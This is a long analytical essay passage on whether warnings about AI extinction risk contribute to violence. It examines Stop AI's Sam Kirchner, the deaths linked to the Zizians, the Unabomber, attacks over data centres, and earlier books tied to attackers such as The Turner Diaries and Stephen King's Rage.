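Shortly before 11 a.m. that Friday, somebody called 911 about a man who was allegedly threatening to harm people near OpenAI's offices. WIRED reported that OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside, and to take off their badges and avoid clothes with the company's logo when they left. According to an internal message, Kirchner had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees", though a senior member of the security team later wrote that there was no sign of an active threat. The next day Stop AI named Kirchner in a public statement, described the assault and warned that he might be a danger to himself or others.

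It is unclear what Kirchner had threatened to do. According to Stop AI's statement, Hall feared that he might get hold of a weapon. A police radio recording from that Friday includes a report that he may already have bought weapons to attack OpenAI sites. By early December, according to a local report that Weiss-Blatt quotes, the police were warning that he could be armed, and callers had told them he threatened to "murder people" at several offices. Yet according to Stop AI's statement, the members were "unaware of any specific threat". Nolan (2026), in *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise*, wrote simply that a man had threatened to attack OpenAI's staff. Somebody outside the group may have heard a real threat, or Hall's fear may have become more definite each time someone passed it on.

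Kirchner did not go on to carry out an attack. He was still missing in April 2026, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). At a livestreamed press conference before her trial, Kaufmyn addressed him on camera and asked him to get in touch. Soon after he vanished, two people who knew him had guessed that he was camping somewhere.

### Whether warnings about AI changed him

Weiss-Blatt blames talk of imminent doom, which she argues creates conditions in which vulnerable people can become dangerous. She collects Kirchner's statements, including his remark that a criminal record doesn't matter if everyone will soon be dead. A critic in City Journal sees in Kirchner and his group nearly everything needed to produce a "righteous assassin", though Kirchner is not known to have killed anyone.

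The timing is a problem for this explanation. Kirchner had said the same alarming things for at least a year, during which he blocked doors and went to court, so his beliefs alone cannot explain why he changed in November 2025. His position in Stop AI had changed, though, through disputes that are common in small organisations. He had lost an argument over the message, the members had elected a leader who disagreed with him, and he could not access the money.

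The belief may still have affected how much the quarrel mattered to him. A softer slogan is a minor disagreement in most campaigns, but Kirchner often talked about the possibility that AI would kill his sister, and to him it may have looked like giving up on her. Friends described him as hot-headed, dogmatic and under strain. If they are right, the idea of extinction made every setback more serious to him but gave him no guidance on how to respond. This is plausible, but it relies on what people remembered after he had frightened them.

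Kirchner is also an awkward example of a reader moved by a text. By 2025 he was giving the interviews and promoting the slogans himself. He was worried enough to join PauseAI's server before he founded anything, so selection is as much of a problem here as it is with Moreno-Gama. The public accounts describe at length what he said but hardly mention what he read.

### A group that recruits and reports

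Stop AI gave Kirchner colleagues, a public role and a series of risks to take. In McCauley and Moskalenko's pyramid of action, he moved with others from legal protest to breaking the law for the cause. Going to jail for a belief can make it harder to question, because the person has already sacrificed something for it. PauseAI's strictness kept its own protests lawful but did not prevent this escalation, because the two men it refused started a bolder group.

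The same closeness meant that members were the first to notice when Kirchner changed. Hall heard him renounce non-violence before the police or OpenAI knew. Within a week the members had refused him money, expelled him, reported him to the police, warned the people he might attack and named him in public, although this was bound to embarrass their campaign. City Journal, which is unsympathetic to Stop AI, gives the group credit for this. The rule of non-violence also helped, because every member had accepted it and nobody had to debate whether renouncing it was serious.

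They also made mistakes. They handled the matter mostly in private from Monday to Thursday, and on Thursday night, hours before he vanished, they judged that he was no immediate threat. Expelling him made it harder for the people who knew him best to monitor him. They seem to have recognized this danger, because their public statement told him that they cared about him and that, as far as they knew, he had not yet crossed a line he couldn't come back from.

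It is also not always clear who belongs to such a group. Stop AI said in April 2026 that it had removed Kirchner and Reichstadter in 2025, but Reichstadter spoke at Kaufmyn's press conference, and Gazetteer SF described him as currently affiliated with the group.

### The six deaths linked to the Zizians

The Zizians are a small circle around Ziz LaSota, a computer engineer who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area to join the rationalists, who try to reason more accurately and act on the results. Many rationalists found each other through Yudkowsky's writing and the forum LessWrong, and AI risk is one of their central concerns. An anonymous critic invented the name "Zizians", and the people it refers to deny that they have a leader or are a group. *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense* (Associated Press, in WTOP News, 2026) links them to six deaths.

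| Date | Who died | What is alleged or reported |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Emma Borhanian, a member of the circle | Curtis Lind, a landlord in Vallejo, California, shot her while a group of people were attacking him |
| December 2022 | Richard and Rita Zajko | Someone shot them at their home in Pennsylvania; their daughter Michelle belongs to the circle |
| 17 January 2025 | Curtis Lind | Someone stabbed him before he could testify about the 2022 attack |
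| 20 January 2025 | David Maland, a US Border Patrol agent, and Ophelia Bauckholt, a member of the circle | Both died in a shootout after agents stopped a car in Vermont |

None of these deaths had led to a verdict by November 2026. Two people accused of attacking Lind in 2022 are charged with murdering Borhanian, on the theory that their attack caused Lind to shoot her in self-defence. Their trial is due to start in January 2027. Another associate is charged with murdering Lind, allegedly to silence him as a witness. In June 2026 prosecutors charged Michelle Zajko with murdering her parents.

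Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murdering Maland in Vermont and could be sentenced to death if convicted. In July 2026 her lawyer complained that he had waited 18 months for the evidence and received little of it, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence* (2026). In September 2026 the court held its first hearing in over a year.

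LaSota faces no charge over any of the killings. She has pleaded not guilty to a federal charge of possessing firearms while a fugitive, and her case stalled for months over whether she was competent to stand trial. Andy Ngo's *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself* reports that on 12 November 2026 she insisted on representing herself, against the judge's advice, and that her separate firearms case in Maryland's state courts had been suspended in August. Ngo is openly hostile to the group and counts eight deaths where the Associated Press counts six.

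### What LaSota's circle believed

LaSota and her friends took ideas that other rationalists were discussing and drew much harsher conclusions from them. The most abstract of these ideas came from decision theory, the study of how to choose well.

Suppose a blackmailer demands $1,000 and threatens damage that would cost his victim $5,000. Under causal decision theory, the victim picks whichever act will cause the best result from now on, so she pays. Under timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky proposed as an alternative in 2010, she chooses as if she were deciding for everyone who reasons as she does, including the version of her in the blackmailer's forecast. If blackmailers can predict who will pay and threaten only those people, someone who would never pay loses nothing.

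The Zizians took this to require resolute opposition to whatever they saw as wrong. That doesn't follow, because refusing helps only if the other side can foresee it and backs off as a result. If the blackmailer threatens everyone regardless and carries out his threats, the woman who refuses loses $5,000 instead of $1,000. Landlords will mostly demand their rent, and police officers will mostly stop cars, whoever they are dealing with, so the theory offers little support for fighting them. No public evidence shows that any of the accused was reasoning about decision theory at the time of a killing.

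They also regarded eating meat as a severe moral wrong and wanted to protect all sentient life, which made them suspicious of people trying to build AI that would be friendly to humans. They accused Yudkowsky's institute and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs rationality workshops, of ignoring animals, misusing donors' money and discriminating against transgender women. LaSota also taught that the two halves of a brain can have different genders and conflicting values.

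### How much of the violence concerned AI

On the public record, very little of the violence linked to the Zizians had to do with AI. The dead were a landlord, a married couple, a border agent and two members of the group. None of them was targeted for work on AI, and the motives alleged so far concern a tenancy dispute and preventing a witness from testifying. The closest the group came to confronting people who worry about AI was in 2019, when LaSota, Borhanian and two others protested in robes and masks outside a CFAR retreat. Some attendees felt threatened, and police arrested the four protesters.

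The man accused of murdering Lind dictated a letter from jail addressed to Yudkowsky, saying that he had once followed him but no longer did. Yudkowsky refused to read it and said "Audience should not be a reward for crime." The letter is one piece of evidence that Yudkowsky's work had mattered to the accused man, but he presented himself as having rejected it.

AI-risk writing probably helped bring these people together. LaSota read LessWrong and moved to California to join the movements around it, and Bauckholt became interested in the rationalists after a CFAR event. Without that writing they might never have met, so it may have been necessary for the deaths in the same weak sense as for Moreno-Gama's alleged attack. By that standard, Bay Area housing prices were also necessary, since they were one reason LaSota and her friends moved onto boats.

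A more serious possibility is that expecting an apocalypse loosens people's restraint in general. A person who thinks the fate of all sentient life depends on her may come to see a lawsuit over rent as an intolerable obstacle. Writing about AI could then contribute to the death of a landlord who has nothing to do with AI. Yudkowsky's fiction also popularised "heroic responsibility", the idea that a person must make sure things turn out right and can't excuse failure by saying she followed the rules. But many other rationalists read the same novel and the same forum, and the killings are linked to only one small circle of them. The other rationalists are the closest this case has to a comparison group, and they suggest that something other than this shared reading probably set the circle apart.

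### Isolation, a dominant figure and unpaid rent

The members were isolated, so they likely heard few objections to what they believed or did. From 2017 some of them lived on boats, including an old tugboat, and later in trailers and box trucks on land that Lind owned. People who knew Bauckholt and Youngblut say both cut off their friends in the year or so before the shootout. Some members also tried to sleep with half the brain at a time, which in practice meant going without sleep. They believed going without sleep would strengthen their commitment.

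LaSota's influence is harder to measure. A CFAR employee said LaSota sought out clever, isolated and very vulnerable people, and the authorities describe her as the apparent leader, which her associates deny. Her ideas evidently held the circle together, but prosecutors have not charged her with ordering or committing a killing, and no court has decided whether she directed any of the violence.

The rent dispute best explains the choice of victims. Members allegedly stopped paying Lind rent during the pandemic, and he sued. Borhanian died during an attack on Lind in 2022. Lind became a witness in the prosecution that followed, and someone then killed him. Michelle Zajko also seems to have grown closer to LaSota as they grieved for Borhanian. Prosecutors date the killing of Zajko's parents to the same winter, although a family grievance alone may explain it.

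Still, very few tenants who owe rent try to kill their landlord. This dispute seems to have turned violent only because the tenants were already isolated and convinced that they must never give way. Their beliefs most plausibly contributed through that conviction, which was more about submission to others than about AI.

### Early and late warnings

Other rationalists worried about LaSota long before anyone died. Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR, tried to keep LaSota out of a fellowship because of her strange beliefs and behaviour at earlier events, but a committee overruled Salamon. After more staff complained, CFAR stopped inviting LaSota. After the 2019 protest, an anonymous rationalist gave the group its name and called it a cult in a published warning.

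The wider community noticed, but it had little power over LaSota except to exclude her. Excluding her protected CFAR's events, but it also left her circle with fewer people who might argue with it. It added to a feud as well, because LaSota's friends believed that CFAR staff had falsely told police the protesters were armed.

Hall and the other members of Stop AI were in a much stronger position than Salamon. They controlled the money Kirchner wanted, they were still talking to him, and they had an alleged assault to report. Salamon had odd theories and disturbing behaviour to report, which the police can't do much about. The difference in how the two communities responded may therefore owe as much to what they saw as to how conscientious they were.

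Kirchner may never have intended to hurt anyone at OpenAI, and the police had several chances to intervene with the Zizians, so the two cases don't establish that early warnings saved lives at OpenAI and late ones cost lives in California and Vermont. The police contacted LaSota after the attack on Lind in 2022 without charging her, arrested her in Philadelphia in January 2023, and lost track of her after she got bail and missed a court date. In Vermont, a hotel employee reported that Youngblut was carrying a gun, and agents watched her and Bauckholt on and off for several days before the stop in which Maland and Bauckholt died.

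## Anti-technology violence from the Unabomber to the attacks over data centres

Kirchner and the Zizians came out of communities that talked constantly about AI. People with no connection to those communities have also attacked scientists, executives and machines out of hostility to technology, some of them decades before warnings about AI reached a wide public. Their history can help us judge how much of this violence would have happened if nobody had written about AI and extinction, which we can't tell from the recent cases alone.

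### Kaczynski's bombs

Ted Kaczynski taught mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, until 1969, and later moved to a cabin in Montana without electricity or running water. Between 1978 and 1995 he posted or planted 16 bombs, which killed three people and injured 23. His early targets were mostly universities and airlines, so the FBI called the case UNABOM, and reporters called him the Unabomber.

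Kaczynski picked most of his victims for what they represented. He injured the president of United Airlines in 1980 and killed the owner of a computer shop in 1985. Over three days in June 1993, his bombs maimed a geneticist and a computer scientist. He killed a public relations executive in 1994, and in 1995 he killed the head of a timber industry group with a parcel addressed to the man's predecessor.

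The killing of the public relations executive is a rare case in which an attacker revealed what had led him to a victim. Kaczynski wrote to *The New York Times* that the man's firm had helped Exxon repair its image after an oil spill, though the firm denied this. He also told the radical environmental journal *Earth First!* in a letter that one of its articles had drawn his attention to the firm. By then he had been building bombs for more than 15 years, so the article can't have made him violent, but without it he might well have killed somebody else.

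### "Industrial Society and Its Future"

Kaczynski set out his reasons in a manifesto of about 35,000 words. He begins by arguing that people have a psychological need to set themselves goals, work hard for them and reach them, with some control over how they do it. He calls this the "power process". He says that for most of history people met this need by working to stay alive, but that industrial society makes survival easy for anyone who obeys, and leaves people to put their effort into substitutes such as hobbies, careers and scientific research. He blames this for much of the depression and frustration of modern life.

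He then argues that reform can't help, because technologies depend on each other and a society can't keep the good ones and drop the rest. Each new technology also looks like an improvement when it arrives. Nobody had to buy a car at first, but cities changed to suit drivers until many people could no longer manage without one. He concludes that only a revolution against the technological system would work, and that it should come soon, because the larger the system grows, the worse its collapse would be.

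A few paragraphs of Kaczynski's manifesto concern intelligent machines. If computer scientists built machines that did everything better than people, he wrote, people might let the machines make all the decisions, and humanity would then be at their mercy. He expected people to rely on the machines a little more each year, until switching them off would amount to suicide, but he didn't expect the machines to seize power. If people kept control, he thought a small elite would hold it and would no longer need everyone else.

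A national newspaper therefore published a version of the warning about AI in 1995, five years before the institute that Yudkowsky and Soares work for was founded. But Kaczynski's case against technology didn't depend on that warning. He mainly objected to the loss of freedom, and he would have objected to it even if AI never worked.

### The decision to print it

In June 1995 Kaczynski sent the manifesto to *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* in the name of an invented group, and promised to stop killing if one of them published it. The FBI and the attorney general, Janet Reno, recommended publication, partly because a reader might recognise the author. The obvious objection was that publication would let a murderer dictate what the papers printed, and that the next bomber might expect the same treatment. The *Post* nevertheless printed the whole text on 19 September, and the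 two papers shared the cost.

Kaczynski's brother David did recognise it. David's wife had already suspected Kaczynski, and David found ideas and phrases that he knew from old letters. He contacted the FBI through a lawyer, and agents arrested Kaczynski in April 1996. Kaczynski pleaded guilty in 1998 and died in prison in 2023.

Publication therefore probably saved lives in the short run. It also gave the manifesto a readership it would hardly have found otherwise. Kaczynski had killed people to get that readership, and he writes in the manifesto that he had to do so to make a lasting impression on the public.

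### Readers who acted, or whom police suspected

The clearest case of Kaczynski's readers committing violence is a Mexican group called Individualists Tending to the Wild. It began sending bombs to nanotechnology and computing researchers in 2011, and one bomb injured two professors at a university near Mexico City that August. The group drew on Kaczynski in its statements, so its members had read him. It also claimed to have killed a biotechnology researcher, but the claim is weak evidence because the group wanted to be feared.

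In these statements, the group also warned that tiny self-copying machines might escape and consume all life on Earth. The engineer Eric Drexler, who wanted nanotechnology to be developed, had described this "grey goo" scenario in a largely enthusiastic 1986 book on the subject. Some of the attackers' fears thus came from writing about extinction risk, though from nanotechnology rather than AI. The group later also rejected Kaczynski's hope for a revolution and moved towards indiscriminate attacks. Because its members adopted only some of his ideas, it is hard to attribute everything they did to him.

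Luigi Mangione is a weaker case. In January 2024, eleven months before the killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, he gave Kaczynski's manifesto four stars out of five on the book site Goodreads. He wrote that Kaczynski had maimed innocent people and was "rightfully imprisoned", but he thought many of the manifesto's predictions had come true. He then quoted a stranger's defence of political violence and called it interesting.

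The review shows that Mangione had read the manifesto and took it seriously. It doesn't show that the manifesto made him violent. Thousands of other people have rated the book on the same site, and health insurance isn't among Kaczynski's main concerns. In a notebook that prosecutors attribute to Mangione, the writer criticises Kaczynski for indiscriminate attacks that made people dismiss his ideas. If Mangione wrote that, he may have learned from Kaczynski about choosing a target but got his grievance from somewhere else.

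Italian authorities detained the most recent alleged follower of Kaczynski in Rome around the beginning of April 2026. *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) describes him as an anarcho-primitivist, meaning an anarchist who wants to abandon civilisation along with the state. He was allegedly planning terrorist acts under Kaczynski's influence, and allegedly ran an Instagram page with more than 200,000 followers. Lubrano doesn't explain how investigators established that influence. Notes on how to apply Kaczynski's advice would be stronger evidence than a photograph of him on the page, which would show only admiration.

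Selection is a problem here too, since people who already hate technology will eventually come across Kaczynski. Still, Mangione had read him, and Moreno-Gama later talked of "Luigi-ing" technology executives. If each man influenced the next, a line of influence runs from Kaczynski's first bombing in 1978 to the attack on Altman's home without involving any modern AI-risk writing. The evidence for each influence is weak, but only slightly weaker than the evidence people have used to blame that writing.

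### Three grievances and two kinds of target

Mauro Lubrano, who studies political violence at the University of Bath, has tried to explain what such attackers have in common. *Stop the Machines* (Lubrano, 2025) sorts hostility to technology by what people think is in danger. A material grievance concerns livelihoods, as when a machine takes a weaver's job. An ontological grievance concerns the kind of life people lead, such as the complaint that technology cuts them off from nature and each other. An existential grievance is the fear that technology threatens humanity's survival.

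The Luddites, English textile workers of the early nineteenth century, had a material grievance. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points out that they first asked for negotiation, regulation and protection, and that some turned to breaking machines only after this had repeatedly failed. Kaczynski's complaint was mostly about what technology does to human nature, while the Mexican group feared that grey goo would wipe out humanity.

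Anti-technology extremism goes further than any of these grievances. It is the belief that technology as a system must be destroyed, with violence if necessary. Lubrano finds it in three movements that otherwise have little in common:

- Insurrectionary anarchists think a technological elite is building a "prison-society". They have mostly attacked property, with exceptions.
- Eco-extremists see technology and nature as enemies in a war, and identify with nature. They don't expect a better society to follow, and they advocate indiscriminate violence.
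- Eco-fascists think technology weakens a supposed bond between a race and its land. They share the far right's readiness for mass killing.

Lubrano says Kaczynski influences all three. Colorado officials similarly warned local police in April 2026 that hostility to technology was giving anarchists, environmental extremists and white supremacists a common goal, according to World Journal's *反對數據中心抗議行動升溫 暴力恐嚇與官員死亡威脅頻傳*.

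AI-risk writing expresses an existential grievance, a category in which Lubrano places a particularly violent strain of extremism. But the extremists he describes have given up on regulation and want to bring down technology as a whole, which they regard as a single "megamachine", whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to cooperate to halt one kind of technology. A reader who decided that governments would never act might share the extremists' despair but would still have no reason to want to end antibiotics or the electricity grid.

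People also have reasons to hate AI that are unrelated to superintelligence. GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology, describes the revival of the anarchist magazine *325*. Its thirteenth issue presents AI as the most visible part of a growing system of surveillance and exploitation. Its contributors also consider technology a threat to humanity's existence, but their argument is about domination. Proof that AI would never escape human control would not reassure them, because human control is much of what they object to.

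Lubrano also divides the attacks by target. Some attackers target infrastructure and companies, such as data centres, power grids and laboratories, often hoping that the whole system will fail without them. Others target people who represent technology, including executives and researchers. Kaczynski mostly attacked people, and firebombing a chief executive's home would also fall into this second category. Incidents of both kinds occurred in spring 2026, but it is far from certain that hostility to technology motivated them all.

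### Gunfire over a data centre

At about 12:45 a.m. on 6 April 2026, four days before the attack on Altman's home, somebody fired 13 rounds at the home of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis. Gibson's eight-year-old son was in the house, but the bullets hit nobody. Gibson found a note on his doorstep with the words "No Data Centers", as Mirror Indy (2026) reported.

The week before, city officials had approved the rezoning of land for a data centre in the Martindale-Brightwood neighbourhood, and Gibson had supported it. Residents of this historically Black neighbourhood had protested for months. Organisers feared environmental damage in a place already polluted by industry, including a lead facility, according to Wu's *Shots fired at home of Indiana politician who found ‘No data centers’*. Many people in the county opposed such projects, but the shooting was the first time the opposition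 had turned violent, according to Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026).

The note is the main public evidence of motive. Police called the shooting "isolated" and "targeted" but did not name a suspect or give a motive. Five months later they had still arrested nobody, according to Scripps News' *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*. The shooting was very likely connected with data centres, but whoever left the note gave no reason for opposing them. Someone who feared extinction from AI might also want to stop data centres, but the local quarrel over land and pollution is a simpler explanation, and nothing made public links the shooting to a text about AI. The neighbourhood group that had opposed the project condemned the violence the same day.

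Officials in other places have received threats, a few over projects that didn't exist. Police in Mt. Shasta, California, said people had threatened the town's leaders over a rumoured data centre that the town had no interest in building. In Marshall, Michigan, police warned the mayor of a death threat nine days after the council voted to suspend new data centres for a year. It is unclear which side the sender was on, according to Tom's Hardware's *Officials nationwide face death threats and gunfire over AI data center projects*.

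Very few of these threats have led to violence. According to World Journal, CNN reviewed more than 100 police reports from the past year and found dozens of threats connected with data centres, but Gibson's case was one of only a handful that involved an attack. The Soufan Center, a security research group, collected posts from X and Reddit for a year and found hundreds with threatening language. The number of such posts jumped in April 2026 and had not fallen back by July. Most of the violent threats concerned infrastructure, and posts that named councillors or planning commissions were a small minority.

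### Fires near Bourges and in Berlin

On the night of 6 to 7 April, arsonists set fire to three electrical installations around Bourges in central France. More than 3,000 households lost power, according to Militarnyi's *Unknown Arson Attack Targets Power Networks Near MBDA and KNDS Factories*. A member of France's Assemblée nationale told the government that the installations supply two arms factories. One makes Caesar howitzers and ammunition, and the other makes missiles. A banner at one site read "Action contre la guerre" ("Action against war").

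Lubrano lists these fires among incidents "related to anti-technology extremism" and says an anarchist cell allegedly set them. The slogan and the choice of factories suggest opposition to war, though an anarchist could oppose both war and technology. The French politician saw the fires as the latest in a series of attacks on the army and arms makers that began in May 2023. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, mentions them alongside sabotage linked to Russia, which isn't evidence that Russia was responsible. If Russia was responsible, the arsonists may not have believed what the banner said. No public evidence shows that these arsonists cared about AI.

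The Berlin case is about equally uncertain. Early in 2026 a group called Vulkangruppe ("volcano group") burned power cables and left thousands of people without electricity, according to Lubrano. In 2024 it had sabotaged Tesla, which makes cars near the city. The earlier attack makes it plausible that hostility to a technology company was part of the motive, and power cables fit the infrastructure track. But Lubrano doesn't explain what the group hoped to achieve by cutting off Berlin's electricity, which isn't an attack on AI in particular.

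### What might have happened without the warnings

Kaczynski attacked a computer scientist and several executives without any modern AI-risk writing to inspire him, so such writing can't be necessary for this kind of violence. If every book and essay about AI and extinction disappeared, people could still lose their jobs, neighbours would still object to data centres, and anarchists would still oppose what they call the prison-society. Some of them would probably attack somebody.

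This doesn't show whether Moreno-Gama, who gave extinction as his reason, would have attacked anyone without the warnings. It also doesn't show that the writing adds nothing. Cigarettes cause most cases of lung cancer, even though people developed the disease before cigarettes existed.

To find out whether the warnings cause more attacks or only give people who would have attacked anyway a new reason, researchers would need to count attacks by motive over time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten people a year attack technology targets over jobs, pollution or surveillance. Warnings about extinction then spread, and three attackers a year start to cite them. If the total rises to 13, the warnings may have added three attacks. If it stays at ten, they may only have changed the reason three attackers gave. Even a rise to 13 could have other causes, because companies were building data centres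 and selling AI to employers while the warnings spread.

Lubrano warns that no comprehensive global database of anti-technology attacks exists, and that researchers have often miscategorised them, frequently classifying even Kaczynski as an environmentalist. He is right, but this weakens his own claim that anti-technology violence has been quietly escalating. A list of recent incidents can't establish a trend without a count of earlier ones, especially when the list includes the fires near Bourges and a shooting over a local building project, neither of which clearly fits his definition of people who want to eradicate technology. The Soufan Center's figures are closer to a count, but they cover threats rather than attacks, and a single year is too short to show what was normal before.

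The writing may have more influence on whom people attack. A dispute over a data centre directs anger at a councillor, a building site or a substation, while a warning about superintelligence directs it at the few companies trying to build such a system. Yet the Mexican group chose computer scientists without the influence of today's warnings. The case against the warnings would be stronger if people who feared extinction repeatedly targeted the heads of AI laboratories over equally famous people elsewhere in the technology industry. So far only one alleged attacker clearly fits that description.

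## Books and essays that earlier attackers had read

Long before anyone blamed AI-risk writing for an attack, several authors learned that a violent man had owned or quoted their work. The texts in four of these cases range from a racist novel that celebrates mass murder to a series of novels that warn of ecological ruin without advocating violence. AI-risk writing is much closer to the ecological novels, but people who argue that books can lead to killings are usually thinking of the racist novel.

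### *The Turner Diaries*

William Pierce, a physicist who became a neo-Nazi organiser, published *The Turner Diaries* as a book in 1978. Its narrator, Earl Turner, joins a white supremacist uprising after the American government has confiscated people's guns. Turner's comrades bomb the FBI's headquarters, take over the country and then kill non-white people all over the world, which Pierce presents as a victory. He also includes a lot of practical detail and shows contempt for "talkers", people who agree with Turner but won't fight. The novel therefore covers every row of the dam example.

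Timothy McVeigh saw an advertisement for the novel *The Turner Diaries* in a gun magazine in the mid-1980s, when he was already worried about gun control. According to *The Turner Legacy* (2016), by the terrorism researcher J. M. Berger, McVeigh gave copies to friends and fellow soldiers and later sold the book at gun shows. In April 1995 he killed 168 people outside a federal building in Oklahoma City with a truck bomb that closely resembled one in the novel. Police found photocopied pages from it in his car, including a passage in which Turner boasts that no politician is beyond the fighters' reach.

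Evidence linking a text to an attack is rarely this strong. It connects the novel to McVeigh's method and the kind of target he chose, and he left the pages in his car so that people would know his reasons. It is weaker evidence that he would not have attacked without the novel, which he had been reading for most of a decade before the bombing. He attacked on the second anniversary of the deaths of 76 people when the FBI stormed a religious sect's compound at Waco, Texas. Pierce said that Waco, not his novel, had inspired the bombing. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but Waco does help explain the timing. McVeigh saw it as a rehearsal for confiscating guns, as a devoted reader of Pierce would have.

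Other attackers linked their own crimes to The Turner Diaries. Robert Mathews, whose gang murdered at least three people in the 1980s, named it The Order after a group in the novel and kept scores of copies for recruits. In 1998 one of three white men who had dragged a disabled black man to his death in Jasper, Texas, told police, "We're starting The Turner Diaries early". David Copeland, whose bombs killed three people in London in 1999, cited the novel in his confession.

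Evidence that an attacker changed after reading a book is less common. Larry Shoemake shot 11 black people in Mississippi in 1996, killing one of them. Strømmen's *The impact of a racist fable* quotes Shoemake's ex-wife, who recalled "a distinct difference in him" after he read the novel. She was looking back after the shooting, but her memory is better evidence of influence than the fact that someone owned a copy.

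Berger attributes at least 200 murders to the novel. He writes in his summary that it "inspired" them, but the table behind that figure lists people reportedly killed by readers, which is a weaker claim. For several of the killers, his only evidence is that they had a copy at home or on a computer. He includes the man arrested for murdering the British MP Jo Cox, although he notes that investigators had not cited evidence that the novel influenced him. He leaves out Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway, because that link was speculative. The Counter Extremism Project's *The Turner Diaries' Ties to Extremists* includes Norway and reaches 248, the sum of the deaths in Oklahoma City, Norway and London.

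| Whom the count includes | Deaths | Deaths outside Oklahoma City |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers reported to have read the novel (Berger) | 200 | 32 |
| Three attacks, including the one in Norway (Counter Extremism Project) | 248 | 80 |
| Only killers who tied their own violence to the novel | 175 | 7 |

Of the cases Berger describes, only The Order, Oklahoma City, Jasper and London meet the stricter rule used in the bottom row. Excluding Oklahoma City, the total can be 7 or 80 depending on the rule. These counts leave out racist murderers who had never read the novel, so they can't show how much difference it made. Berger also relied on press reports, and he points out that reporters mentioned the novel more readily after McVeigh made it famous. He thinks they have exaggerated its influence relative to other books, but have also missed many smaller crimes in which it played a part.

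Berger also compares *The Turner Diaries* with similar novels. Pierce wrote a second, *Hunter*, about a man who murders mixed-race couples, and his organisation published a third. Conspirators in the Oklahoma City bombing owned both, but neither has been nearly as influential as *The Turner Diaries*. Berger thinks it was more influential because Pierce kept the story simple, left the ideology vague enough for any racist to fill in, and repeatedly shamed readers who talk but don't act. That is plausible, but *Hunter* also glorifies murder, and *The Turner Diaries* may have had more influence partly because it became notorious.

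Berger argues that extreme action can become a rational choice for a reader who believes disaster is about to overtake all of society. This argument also applies to other kinds of warnings. But Pierce combined that belief with a call to kill, so we can't infer from his novel what effect the belief has on its own.

Pierce never withdrew the book. He held up Mathews as an example, and after Oklahoma City he sometimes approved of the bombing and sometimes didn't. In 1996 a New York publisher reissued the novel and advertised on the cover that many people wanted it banned. Berger argues that McVeigh wrecked the movement he had hoped to inspire, and that only the novel benefited on his side. Online booksellers stocked it until shortly before January 2021, according to GNET. By then free copies had been online for years, so anyone who wanted it could still get it. ICCT, a counter-terrorism research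 centre, reports that a racist gunman in Jacksonville, Florida, was still using one of its phrases in 2023.

### Stephen King's *Rage*

Stephen King published *Rage* in 1977 under the name Richard Bachman. The narrator is a boy who takes a gun to school and holds his algebra class hostage. King doesn't endorse this, but he lets the boy explain himself at length, and most of the hostages end up taking the boy's side.

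Two teenagers took classes hostage in 1988 and 1989, and a third killed a teacher and two other people at his school in 1996, according to a list from *The Guardian* quoted in *A Woman Reading All of Stephen King's Work Learns the Horrifying Reason*. In December 1997 Michael Carneal shot and killed three fellow students in Kentucky.

The links to *Rage* vary in strength. Boog wrote in *Stephen King Publishes 99-Cent Kindle Single About Guns* that four teenagers had cited the book after attacking their schools. The hostage-taker of 1989 is the clearest case of imitation, since he chose an algebra class, as in the novel. In a 1999 speech quoted by LADbible, King told librarians he couldn't be sure that Carneal had read the novel, but that reporters had mentioned a copy in his locker and it seemed likely. King considered that enough reason to ask his publisher to let the book go out of print.

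In his 2013 essay *Guns*, Stephen King explained why he had withdrawn his novel *Rage* from sale. He wrote that the book had not broken the school attackers who read it or turned them into killers, and that it spoke to them because they were "already broken". But he considered it a "possible accelerant", and compared leaving it on sale to leaving petrol where a boy who likes starting fires can reach it.

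King thus accepts that troubled boys were drawn to the book, which is selection, and still thinks it may have made an attack by one of them more likely, which is influence. Both explanations can be true, though people often treat them as rivals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 boys are close to attacking their schools and 5 per cent of them do. If a book raises the share to 6 per cent, it causes two more attacks by boys who were already dangerous.

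No one knows whether *Rage* did anything of the kind. Withdrawing it didn't settle the question, because school shootings continued for many other reasons and second-hand copies still circulate. LitReactor (2017) objected that keeping the novel out of print encourages people to think that violent books make violent boys. Business Insider's *This Stephen King Novel Will Never Be Printed Again* quotes King himself as saying that the book "told unpleasant truths" and that anyone should feel a qualm about covering them up. He still withdrew it because he judged that it "might be hurting people".

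His decision was reasonable, partly because it did little harm. No court or government ordered it, and readers lost one early novel by an author who has written dozens. Withdrawing a warning about a real danger would do more harm. If Yudkowsky and Soares took their book off the market and turned out to be right, the public would have lost information it needed, and an obsessive reader could still find the same argument in a podcast.

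### The essays in Breivik's compendium

On 22 July 2011, Breivik killed eight people with a bomb in Oslo and 69 more at a Labour Party youth camp. Hours earlier he had emailed a compendium of about 1,500 pages to roughly 1,000 people, according to The Washington Times (2012). He had copied much of it from other people's writing, including passages from Kaczynski's manifesto.

Breivik quoted Robert Spencer, an American who runs the website Jihad Watch, 64 times, according to a *New York Times* report reposted by Just International as *Killings in Norway Spotlight Anti-Muslim Thought in U.S.* More than one in ten of Breivik's web citations led to prominent anti-Muslim sites, according to *Analysis of Norwegian Terrorist's Manifesto Shows Influence of Anti-Muslim Bigots*, by the American Muslim advocacy group MPAC.

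Spencer and the others warned that Islam was conquering the West, and some of them accused Europe's politicians of letting it happen. The Southern Poverty Law Center's *American Anti-Muslim Activists Throw Devoted Follower Breivik Under Bus* (2011) accuses Spencer of spreading hatred and paranoia, but doesn't claim that he told anyone to kill.

The accusation helps explain whom Breivik attacked. He hated Islam, yet most of his victims were young white Norwegians. Bruce Bawer, an American critic of Islam living in Oslo, explained in the Middle East Forum's *Inside the Mind of the Oslo Murderer* that Breivik held the Labour Party responsible for Muslim immigration and considered its current and future leaders guilty of treason. A man who believes that politicians are betraying his civilisation may well be angrier with them than with the people he sees as invaders.

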